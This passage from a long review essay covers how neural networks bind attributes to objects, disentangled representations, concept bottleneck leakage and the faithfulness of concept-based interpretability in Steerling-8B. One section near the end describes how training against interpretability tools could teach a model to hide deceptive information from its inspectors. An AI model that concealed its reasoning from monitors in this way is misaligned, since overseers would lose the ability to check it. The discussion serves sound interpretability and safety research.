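N is a bell curve centred on the place i_P, and its width σ also depends on the place. Each square bracket is 1 for the group that the name or the pointer picks out and 0 for all others, and the weights w come from the data. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to a Gemma model's actual predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. Using only the place, treated as exact, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from assuming that all answers are equally likely.

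The mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. It persisted with some filler text between the groups, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the information about order nearly vanished from the first half of the passage, except for the first group. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses the same three mechanisms to explain binding. So the 2023 account of matching tags describes short passages well, but models combine several imperfect clues in longer ones.

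### Twins, changes and flocks

Identical things are difficult for all these methods, because only their position distinguishes them. In slot attention, two patches with the same vector get the same score from every slot, so the slots divide both patches in the same proportions. Without the added information about position, no slot could represent one of two identical cardinals without the other. DINOv2 separates identical red cars in its middle layers, but increasingly groups them together towards the top. This seems to be a side effect of learning categories, since the top layers also contain less information about position.

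Singal found the same tendency across many photographs. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The resemblance between patches of the same class doesn't fully explain this gap, because comparing their vectors directly gave a difference of only about 5 to 6 points. In a passage about two people called Ann, the lexical mechanism would presumably fail too, and the model would have to rely on order. Gur-Arieh's experiments don't test this, because every name in them is different.

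Position is not enough to identify objects that move. Slots start at random for each picture, so the cardinal may be in slot 1 for one photograph and slot 2 for the next, with nothing to connect them. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes how SAVi and SAVi++ extended slots to video, using predictions of movement and depth to keep them consistent from frame to frame. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) comes closer to what Marcus asked for by separating an object's identity from its appearance.

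Continuity helps only while an object is in view. If a cardinal flies behind a tree and a cardinal comes out, it may not be the same bird, and Marcus notes that people use their knowledge of the world to decide. With separate records, a model can represent the same bird as one record with a gap, or different birds as two records, but it may still choose the wrong answer. In text, the difficulty is that a fact may stop being true, as when Ann stops liking pie. The model then has to replace a link it has already made. Researchers have begun to study this process in work such as *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026).

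With groups, it is unclear what counts as one thing. A flock of geese may fly in a V although no goose is V-shaped, so the flock needs its own record of attributes, as does each goose. Greff and colleagues observe that what counts as an object depends on the context and the task, and that even a tree or a river is hard to define formally. In slot attention, the number of slots indirectly determines what counts as one object. With three slots and thirty geese, several birds have to share a slot. With thirty-one slots, each goose could have its own, but the flock would not have one.

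Parts of objects cause a similar problem. Singal found that the probe groups a mug's handle with the mug as readily as it groups any two patches of the mug. This is correct if the mug is the object, but not if someone wants to know which part is the handle. Slots and tags both produce a flat collection of individuals. A concept graph would also need links to record that this handle is part of this mug and that this goose is a member of that flock.

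## Separating the attributes of one thing

A slot or a tag keeps the features of one bird together, but those features may still be mixed up. In the vector in a cardinal's slot, for example, every number that depends on colour might also vary with the bird's size and pose. Disentanglement gives each attribute its own part of the representation. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) defines a disentangled representation as one in which single units respond to changes in one factor of variation and hardly at all to changes in others. A factor of variation is anything that can differ between pictures, such as size or lighting. Other definitions allow a group of units per factor, which suits colour because it has three dimensions.

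A network can have either disentanglement or binding without the other. In the table of the two birds, disentanglement separates the columns, while binding links the entries in each row. Units that each respond to only one of red, blue, cardinal or jay separate colour from species but, like the four-word list, don't show which colour belongs to which species. Many tests of disentanglement avoid this problem by showing one object at a time. Each picture in dSprites, a common test set, shows one white shape on a black background. The shape's outline, position, size and rotation vary between pictures.

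### How a β-VAE presses factors apart

Much of the work on disentanglement uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), the model behind Chang's generative version of CODL. Its encoder gives each hidden variable a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its decoder receives μ plus random noise of size σ. For one variable, the penalty for departing from a standard normal distribution is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

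If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every picture, the penalty is 0, but the variable is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the picture. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82. The penalty therefore discourages encoding information in the variable. A β-VAE strengthens this effect by multiplying the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1.

Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The VAE spread the two positions over four variables, while the β-VAE used two.

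A high penalty explains why the model uses few variables, but not why each variable should match one attribute. Burgess and colleagues suggest that this happens because the encoder must set the noise for each variable separately. Suppose a good reconstruction needs position to within 0.1 but size only to within 0.5. If each factor has its own variable, the encoder can use those two noise levels. If both variables mix position and size equally, both need a noise level of 0.1 to keep position accurate, which raises the total penalty by 1.49. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) supports this explanation with a fuller analysis. However, if two factors need the same precision, mixing them doesn't raise the penalty, so this mechanism can't separate them.

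*A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that raising β also makes reconstructions worse. When Burgess and colleagues gradually increased how much information a simplified model could pass on about dSprites, the model encoded position first, then size, shape and finally rotation. This order reflects how many pixels each factor affects. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes models with β = 4 that ignored a cube's rotation and drew the cube as a cylinder, though in the right colour and place. Such models could also leave out a small wing patch that identifies a bird's species.

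### Why the data cannot choose the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled examples alone can't determine the factors. Imagine a program that draws birds from two independent factors, colour z₁ and size z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

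u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is 0. Normal variables that come from such a rotation are independent if their covariance is zero, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normals.

| | Colour and size (z₁, z₂) | Turned axes (u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|---|
| A bird | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
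| The same bird with only its colour changed | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

A second program could start with u₁ and u₂, turn them back into colour and size, and draw the same birds. Both programs produce every picture with the same probability, so even an unlimited supply of pictures wouldn't show which program made them. A method that recovers colour and size has disentangled the first program's factors but completely mixed the second's.

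The proof covers other distributions too. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, their possible values fill a square, and rotating it visibly produces a diamond. The proof therefore converts each factor to a normal variable, rotates, and converts back. For example, the point (0.84, 0.5) converts to about (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, −0.71), and converts back to (0.76, 0.24). Both coordinates have changed, but the points still fill the square evenly.

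Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases, assumptions built into the model that also have to be true of the data. *From Core to Detail* (2026) assumes that different variables change the picture in perpendicular directions. If a unit of colour moves the picture by (3, 0) and a unit of size moves it by (0, 1), then a unit along each of the turned axes moves it by (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71). These moves aren't perpendicular, so the assumption excludes the turned axes. If colour and size had equally strong effects, the turned moves would still be perpendicular, and the assumption wouldn't exclude them. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows that the factors are recoverable even then, as long as at most one of them is normally distributed.

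Real attributes may not satisfy this assumption. For example, a bird's size and its distance from the camera change a picture in similar ways. *From Core to Detail* aims only to find the same variables in every training run, since nobody knows the true factors behind natural pictures. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats this consistency as separate from agreement with the true factors, so a method could find the same wrong axes in every run.

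### More than 12,000 models

Locatello's team also tested how well existing methods worked in practice. They trained 12,600 models, using six variants of the VAE at six strengths on seven sets of simple pictures, with 50 random starts for each combination. They then scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

The mutual information gap compares how much information the two most informative variables carry about a factor, while modularity measures whether each variable depends on only one factor. If two variables encode only colour, and encode it equally well, modularity is perfect but the gap for colour is zero. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that the measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

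The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the random start. The researchers also found no reliable way to tell good models from bad ones without labels. They compared a model trained with the settings that had scored best in one run against a randomly chosen model. On the same data and measure, the model with the chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on different data, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

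### Learning from pairs

Weak supervision gives a network some information about the factors without labelling them all. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses three kinds: labels for some factors, pairs of pictures that share a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor, such as the size of the bird in each picture.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of observations in which only some factors change, such as two nearby frames of a video. If a bird changes colour but not size, one number changes on the original axes but both change on the turned ones. A learner that knows that exactly one factor changed can therefore reject the turned axes. Locatello and colleagues prove that knowing how many factors changed is enough to separate the factors, without knowing which ones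 changed. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and that the pairs vary enough to single out each one. If two factors always change together, the learner can't separate them.

The practical method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't require the number of attributes that differ between the two pictures. It measures how much each variable's distribution differs between them, and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest differences. With differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55. The program averages the two variables below the threshold across the pictures, which forces them to encode what the pictures share, and leaves the third unaveraged so that it can encode the change.

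The researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of pictures with 9,000 trained on single pictures, using five datasets, including photographs of a real robot arm. The models trained on pairs were clearly better, and they remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to choose the best models trained on single pictures. Reconstruction error alone was enough to choose among the models trained on pairs. But the researchers made the pairs from known factors and ensured that some stayed the same within each pair. Pairs from ordinary video would also have to show the same object, so learning attributes this way depends partly on tracking instances.

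### How many labels naming takes

Even perfectly separated variables still have to be matched to human concepts. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) assume that another method has already separated the variables, and calculate how many labelled examples this matching requires. They predict each concept from all the variables at once, with a penalty that favours using only one. They then choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total weight.

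For d concepts, the program finds the right matching with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

Here σ measures the noise in the labels, p is the number of terms used to describe each variable, E is the accuracy needed to tell the right variable from the others, and c depends on how correlated the variables are. With σ = 0.1, p = 1, E = 0.5, c = 2 and δ = 0.05, ten concepts need 511 examples and a thousand need 913. The number of examples therefore grows slowly with the number of concepts, but each example needs a label for every concept.

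The guarantee requires nearly uncorrelated variables. Every correlation must be below 1/14, or below 1/62 (about 0.016) when c = 2. In experiments, the method also worked with stronger correlations. The next table shows the share of variables that the method's linear version matched wrongly, and how well the matched variables predicted the concepts, where 1 is perfect.

| Data and source of the variables | 10 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | Prediction with 10,000 labels |
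|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Simulated time series, iVAE | 56% | 20% | 2% | 0.28 |
| Rendered objects, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 3% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Rendered objects, iVAE | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0.48 |

Matching needs few labels if the variables are well separated, as in the first row. But a correctly matched variable can still predict its concept poorly, as in the second row, where the method matched every iVAE variable correctly with 10,000 labels. The guarantee therefore covers naming the attributes, and most of the difficulty of separating them remains.

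### Moving Paris to Japan

Language models learn attributes from text without these losses. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether researchers can find a feature for one attribute and change it without affecting the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with its own attributes, such as country, language and time zone for cities.

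The test copies part of one activation vector into another. A researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and on "Paris is in the country of", then replaces the country feature in the second run with its value from the first. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the first is the country feature. If Paris is (2, 5) and Tokyo is (7, 1), the new vector is (7, 5). The model should now answer "Japan", but given "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French" after the same replacement.

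The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. The Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. For Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues report these Disentangle scores:

| Method | How it finds the feature | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | copies everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
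| PCA | directions in which activations vary most | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | dictionary entries that predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | directions that a probe relies on | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | neurons chosen by training on replacements | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | DBM, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | directions chosen by training on replacements | 56.5 | 57.3 |
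| MDAS | DAS, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A method that changed nothing would score about 50, with an Iso score near 100 and a Cause score near 0. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly lower, so its entries were hardly useful for editing attributes on this test. Even MDAS scored far below 100. For new cities, it changed the target attribute 57% of the time and preserved the others 90% of the time, compared with 73% and 51% for DAS. Its extra training therefore protects the other attributes but makes the intended change succeed less often.

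Later studies mostly agree that supervised directions work best. *MIB* (2025) reports that DAS was the strongest method for isolating a city's country in Gemma 2 2B, and that copying the whole vector failed. In *HyperDAS* (2025), Sun, Huang and colleagues trained a second network to read a description such as "the country of a city" and choose which words and directions to edit. This method achieved the best results yet on RAVEL, using Llama 3 8B. They warn that such a powerful tool might insert information into the model instead of finding what is already there.

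*SAEBench* (2025) makes the test easier for sparse autoencoders by training a mask to select which entries to copy. *C²R* (2026) reports that, on a test of this kind, an autoencoder trained with a new constraint only matched an ordinary one, although the constraint reduced feature splitting and absorption. Reducing those two faults therefore doesn't necessarily make attributes easier to edit separately.

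### Looking for whole attributes at once

An attribute has values that exclude one another, so it is more than a direction. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure to search for attributes without labels. In its scheme, an object can be both red and a sphere, because colour and shape are different attributes, but it can't be both red and blue. The paper's method, Compositional Concept Extraction, looks for vectors that combine by addition, so that "red sphere" is a weighted sum of "red" and "sphere".

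To find out what such vectors look like, they separately averaged CLIP's vectors for pictures of red objects, blue objects, spheres and so on, and subtracted the overall average from each. The colour vectors were roughly perpendicular to the shape vectors, but not to each other. If there are three equally common colours, their vectors add up to zero after the subtraction, so they can't all be perpendicular. They might instead point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart. PCA can't represent the colours like this, because its directions are all perpendicular.

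The method searches for a small subspace in which the data form tight, well-separated clusters. It treats the subspace as an attribute and the cluster centres as its values. It then removes that subspace from the data and repeats the search, so each new attribute is perpendicular to the earlier ones. The user has to specify in advance how many attributes and values to find, and name them afterwards.

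The researchers compared the results with the averages from labelled examples, using pictures of single solids, photographs of birds, and true and false statements. They also tested how well scores for separate concepts predict a combination such as "small white bird".

| | Solids | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the labelled averages: new method | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.804 |
| Similarity to the labelled averages: best other method | 0.745 | 0.719 | 0.686 |
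| Predicting combinations: new method | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Predicting combinations: best other method | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.551 |
| Predicting combinations: labelled averages | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |

The new method found individual concepts much more accurately, but on birds and statements it was slightly worse than the best alternative at predicting combinations. It also found concepts that nobody had labelled, such as birds in people's hands. The perfect score for combinations on the pictures of solids shows that colour and shape can be separated, but it does not test binding, because each picture contained only one object.

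### When attributes depend on one another

If every cardinal in a collection is red and every jay is blue, colour and species always change together. Fokkema and colleagues point out that no amount of data can then show which of two perfectly correlated variables a concept matches. Adding a few dyed birds would solve the problem by breaking the correlation.

Other dependencies are part of the facts themselves. A city's country determines its continent, but RAVEL rewards a method for making the model place Paris in Japan while still placing it in Europe. A model that stored the two attributes separately but inferred the continent from the country would lose points, even though the inference is sensible. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses MDAS to isolate the language of cities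 in Llama 3.1 8B, and samples training examples about language five times as often as examples about the other attributes.

Logical dependence doesn't explain every difficult pair. Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, although neither determines the other and they are only weakly correlated. Both answers are numbers, so the model may handle them in similar ways.

Attributes can have separate variables without being independent. Researchers in causal representation learning, the field Fokkema starts from, look for separate variables that may influence one another. A concept graph could likewise store country and language separately and link them to show that one helps to predict the other.

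The meaning of a value can also depend on the concept. Red hair is closer to orange, while red wine is closer to purple. Suppose hue is an angle with pure red at 0 degrees, and brown hair is at 30, red hair at 20, white wine at 50 and red wine at −15. Going from brown to red hair changes the hue by −10 degrees, while going from white to red wine changes it by −65, so adding the same "red" vector can't produce both changes. Stein and colleagues acknowledge a more extreme case, "hot dog", whose meaning isn't the sum of "hot" and "dog".

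One solution is to store the measured colour in the same variables for every kind of thing, and set the range that counts as red separately for each concept. For hair, "red" would then cover the reddest shades that hair normally has. This separates colour from the kind of thing, but the word "red" still depends on both, so a designer has to decide whether a unit named "red" should respond to a fixed range of shades or to whatever people would call red.

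## The argument that grouped features are easier to understand

Naming a unit "red" is supposed to help people understand the network, whatever range of shades the designer chooses for it. This is one of the two main benefits Chang expected from tying features to concepts. The full argument has five premises.

1. People understand things in terms of concepts.
2. The label on a feature describes what the feature encodes.
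3. The labelled features carry the decision.
4. The list of concepts covers what the network uses.
5. People who see the labelled features can therefore predict or correct the network better.

The first four give a reason to expect the fifth, which experiments with people can also test directly.

### Whose concepts?

Explanations in terms of pixels are often ambiguous. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a red sports car. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected a network's answer, will highlight the car, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to a car, to something red or to something sporty. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues tested how well people read such maps, using networks trained on pictures with captions printed on them. The researchers knew whether each network relied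 on the caption or on the rest of the picture. People who saw the saliency maps chose correctly between the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The main difficulty with the premise is that people have different concepts. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ), which a patient couldn't follow. Marconato and colleagues therefore define interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a particular person. On this definition, no list of concepts is interpretable in general. This limits the premise but doesn't refute it, because a designer who knows the users can choose a list that suits them. Labels from an existing dataset are riskier, because the labellers may have used a familiar name to mean something different from what the user means by it.

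### When the decimals carry the answer

A unit's score can match its label and still carry information that the label doesn't contain. This problem is called leakage. Suppose a concept bottleneck has to distinguish male cardinals from male summer tanagers, which are both red. If "red" is the only concept, its correct label is always 1, so nobody could use the labels to tell the species apart.

Training can get around this by giving cardinals a score of 0.98 and tanagers 0.92. The second part of the network then computes 200 × (score − 0.95), which is 6 for a cardinal and −6 for a tanager, and gives the right species a probability of 0.998. The table compares this network's losses with those of a network that scores every bird 1, assuming equal numbers of each species and equal weight on both losses.

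| | Every score is 1 | Scores of 0.98 and 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0 | 0.05 |
| Prediction loss | 0.69 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Training therefore favours the leaky scores. Rounded to the nearest whole number, they match every label, so the concept appears perfectly accurate. But attributing the answer to redness is misleading, because both birds are red and the network separates them by the decimals. Correcting a score can also make the answer wrong. If someone sees that a tanager is red and sets the score to 1, the sum becomes 10 and the answer changes to cardinal.

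In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in early bottlenecks in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, being a 4 and being a 5. A 7 and an 8 are neither, so correct concept labels can't distinguish them, but the network's concept scores did so better than chance. The obvious remedies reduced the leakage but didn't eliminate it. The same year, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that the concepts in bottlenecks didn't correspond to meaningful parts of the pictures. This is weaker evidence, since saliency maps are hard to interpret.

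Later work developed ways to measure leakage. One compares how much information a score gives about the answer with how much the correct label gives. In the example of the red birds, the label gives no information about the species, while the score gives one bit, enough to choose between two equally likely answers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure based on this comparison and another for information that leaks from one concept into another. These measures predicted well how models respond when someone corrects a concept.

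Marconato and colleagues treat leakage as a failure of disentanglement. Their test holds one factor fixed, changes the others, and records the largest resulting change in the unit meant to represent the fixed factor. Swapping a cardinal for an equally red tanager lowers the "red" score from 0.98 to 0.92, so the unit fails the test.

A disentangled unit may still be hard to interpret. For example, a unit might depend only on hue but assign 0.1 to red, 0.2 to blue and 0.9 to orange. Someone who had learned these three values couldn't guess what 0.5 means. Marconato and colleagues therefore require alignment, a stronger condition than disentanglement. In the simplest case, each unit corresponds to one of the person's own concepts and rises or falls steadily with it.

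Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the information in the decimals, but in the example it also reduces the network to guessing the species. A better remedy is to add the missing concept, here the black face of the male cardinal, so that the network can use it to separate the birds. When designers can't find every missing concept, they can provide a separate channel for the remaining information, as Havasi and colleagues did in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). People can then see that some information has no name, though they can't see what it is. Concept embedding models give each concept a whole vector, and Parisini's team found substantial leakage in them under every setting it tried.

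Large language models can have the same fault. Madsen and colleagues describe a hypothetical concept labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. Even if a program calculated exactly how much this concept contributes to an output, the label would still be incomplete. In Steerling-8B, using correct labels early in training limits leakage, but by the end of the second stage the model relied entirely on its own scores, so the loss for predicting words could influence what those scores encode. The team reports four measures of interpretability: whether the scores match the labels, whether known and discovered concepts overlap, how much the concepts contribute, and whether their vectors favour suitable words. None of these tests what else an individual score encodes.

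### What makes an attribution faithful

An accurately labelled feature is little help in understanding a network that produces its output by other means. Madsen and colleagues give five conditions for trusting an attribution, a measure of how much each concept contributed to an output.

| Condition | Requirement | Basis in Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The feature takes part in computing the output | Its vector is one term in the final sum |
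| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of a change to within a stated error | Exact for changes to that sum |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the change | The model trains on hidden words and, later, on added concept vectors |
| Interpretation | The description fits what the feature encodes | A human study of names, and ratings by a language model |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the output | About 89% in the final version |

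In the earlier example of Steerling's final sum, "songbirds" contributed 1.8 to the score for "cardinal", and removing it lowered the score by exactly 1.8. The two amounts may not match when the change is made in an earlier layer, because the change passes through nonlinear steps before it reaches the sum.

Validity matters because a strange input may affect a model's output as well as the change being tested. One way to measure how much the word "red" matters in a prompt is to hide it and see how the output changes. Steerling is trained on text with hidden words, so a prompt with a missing word resembles its training data. An ordinary next-word model is not trained this way, so its output might change because the gap is unlike anything in its training. Steerling's first version did not meet the validity condition for steering, because its training had not included added concept vectors.

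Even perfect agreement in the last step doesn't show why a concept is active. Earlier layers might select "cardinal" for some other reason and then activate "songbirds" because the two usually go together. Switching off "songbirds" would still lower the score by 1.8, but the concept would be as much a result of the decision as a cause of it. Madsen and colleagues accept a similar limit. They claim inherent interpretability only for specified questions about the model, and don't claim that people can understand every part of it.

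### How much runs through the concepts

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues compare the contributions of the known concepts k̂, the discovered concepts û and the remainder ε to the score of a word with weights W:

share = (|k̂·W| + |û·W|) / (|k̂·W| + |û·W| + |ε·W|)

In the "cardinal" example, the known concepts contribute 2.3, the discovered ones 1.3 and the remainder 0.4, so known and discovered concepts together account for 3.6 of 4.0, or 90%. Steerling's averages on text it had not trained on are close to this.

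| Stage of training | Known and discovered concepts | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| Second | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Following instructions | 89.3% | 10.7% |

These figures combine the known concepts with the discovered ones. In the example, the known concepts alone account for 57.5%. The combined share can therefore be high even when the concepts that people chose account for much less.

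The formula can also give a high share when the contributions cancel. If the known concepts add 5, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the share is 10/11, or 91%, although the final score of 1 equals the remainder's contribution. Removing the remainder is a better test, and when Guide Labs did this with the base model, it found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that known and discovered concepts together supply most of what those benchmarks require, but it doesn't show how much each kind contributes.

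### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs used a language model to name its concepts, and such a model can produce a plausible name for a meaningless collection of words. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested the names on people. For each concept c, they listed the words w that are unusually common in passages with that label, measured by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

For example, if "beak" makes up 0.5% of the words in passages about songbirds and 0.005% of words overall, its lift is 100.

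In the first part of the study, nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They named each list themselves and rated how clearly it formed a recognisable concept, from 1 (least clear) to 5 (clearest). Of the ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

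| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' language model | 3.98 |
| People in the first part | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library taxonomy | 2.08 |

The language model's names beat the human ones in 62% of paired comparisons. The advantage was larger for lists that people had found clear, which suggests that its names described a real pattern. But the sample was about 0.1% of the 33,732 concepts, and some concepts needed expertise that the raters may not have had.

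The study also tested the names against text rather than against Steerling's features. The words came from passages that a separate labelling program had assigned to each concept, so the ratings don't depend on Steerling. To test Steerling itself, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the words that its vector makes more likely. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 after the first stage of training and 3.81 in the final version. The earlier rating is more informative because the second stage trained Steerling to produce a concept's typical words when its vector was added.

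### Can training only make a model look understandable?

In *simulus shortform*, the pseudonymous simulus objects that training Steerling to match concept labels is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname among AI safety writers for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. The model may learn to produce the expected readings on the tool and otherwise behave as before. simulus worries that Steerling could appear interpretable even though its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

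The objection fails for Steerling's last step, because the concepts are terms in the sum that produces the output, so changing one changes the output. The objection is stronger when it is about what the concepts mean. Training pushes each score to match its label, so a match is weak evidence that the score encodes only what the label describes, or that the earlier layers reasoned with that concept. Shani points out that researchers still lack criteria for distinguishing concepts a model really encodes from features that merely correlate with the training objective.

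The technique's danger depends on what the training rewards. Training on labels for a passage's topic is unlikely to teach a model to hide information. Rewards based on which concepts the model uses to make a decision, which Madsen and colleagues suggest as future work, would be riskier. For example, if training penalised the use of a deception concept, the model could learn to lower that concept's score while carrying the same information through discovered concepts or the remainder. The score would then be least reliable in the cases people most wanted to check.

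### Concepts that have no name

A list of concepts that people already have may leave out what a network actually uses. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued this in 2025 in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Their premise is that people and machines have different concepts, and they propose inventing new words for the ones that don't match. These words should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. People already understand length and variety, so this shows that a model can learn a new word from people, but it is weaker evidence that people can learn a new concept from a model.

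In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tested that directly on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from example positions and apply it to others, and if the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

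Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. They learned from examples, without a list of names or definitions.

This supports Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's claim that a network can have useful concepts outside the human vocabulary. It also shows that people can learn a concept they have no word for. A concept graph could give such a concept a node and a set of exemplars, and leave the name for later. But the study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The participants were also among the best players in the world, and the researchers had already discarded concepts that the weaker program couldn't learn. Most users of a language model are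 in a much worse position to learn its unfamiliar concepts.

Some concepts missing from a list of known concepts are easy to describe once found. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the roughly 100,000 discovered concepts include British spellings, typing errors, damaged text characters and words for "you" in six languages. The company identified them from the words each one makes more likely. Discovered concepts cluster around 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence score calculated from the model's vectors, and known ones around 0.35 to 0.45. But a language model rated the two groups about equally clear, mostly 7 or 8 out of 10.

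These results support the premise about coverage, because a system can start with a fixed list and add to it. They don't establish that people could understand everything on the longer list. The naming method suits concepts that affect particular words, such as British spellings, but it would probably work less well for a step in planning an argument, which might influence many words slightly. Researchers must also choose whose concepts take priority. A fixed list may erase useful distinctions, but Shani notes that a model's own concepts may drift from human ones.

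### Can people predict the network better?

A short list of concepts can contain enough information to predict a model's behaviour. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to reduce a Llama model's activations at each word to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A second language model takes this list as input and answers questions about the Llama model, such as whether it assumes the user is a woman. With enough training, the second model answered questions about users roughly as well as a model given all the activations.

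The reader in this experiment is a second model trained together with the list, which makes it a poor substitute for a person. When the first model treated a user as male, the relevant concepts included mentions of the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The second model can learn what these concepts mean in context, but a person might think the conversation was about somebody called Jeff. The list is still useful for checking an answer. In one case the first model explained a refusal by citing the user's safety, while the second cited legal liability. Huang and colleagues then found that concepts about liability were active.

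Experiments with people give less encouraging results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of flats with help from a model that used either two or eight features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants could see how the model weighted each feature. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights didn't help people follow the model's advice when they should have, and it made them worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to consider. The features were simple and accurately named, so imperfect labels can't explain the failure.

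*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) tested explanations based on concepts that specialists already know. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin cancer from images without help, with an AI system's predictions, and with predictions explained by the visual signs that dermatologists look for. The predictions alone improved accuracy. Adding the explanations did not significantly improve it further, but increased the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system.

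More trust is useful only if people trust correct predictions. In *HIVE*, from 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested explanations that included matches between parts of a picture and similar parts of training pictures, which resemble comparisons with exemplars. The explanations made people more likely to believe the network even when it was wrong, and didn't help them enough to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

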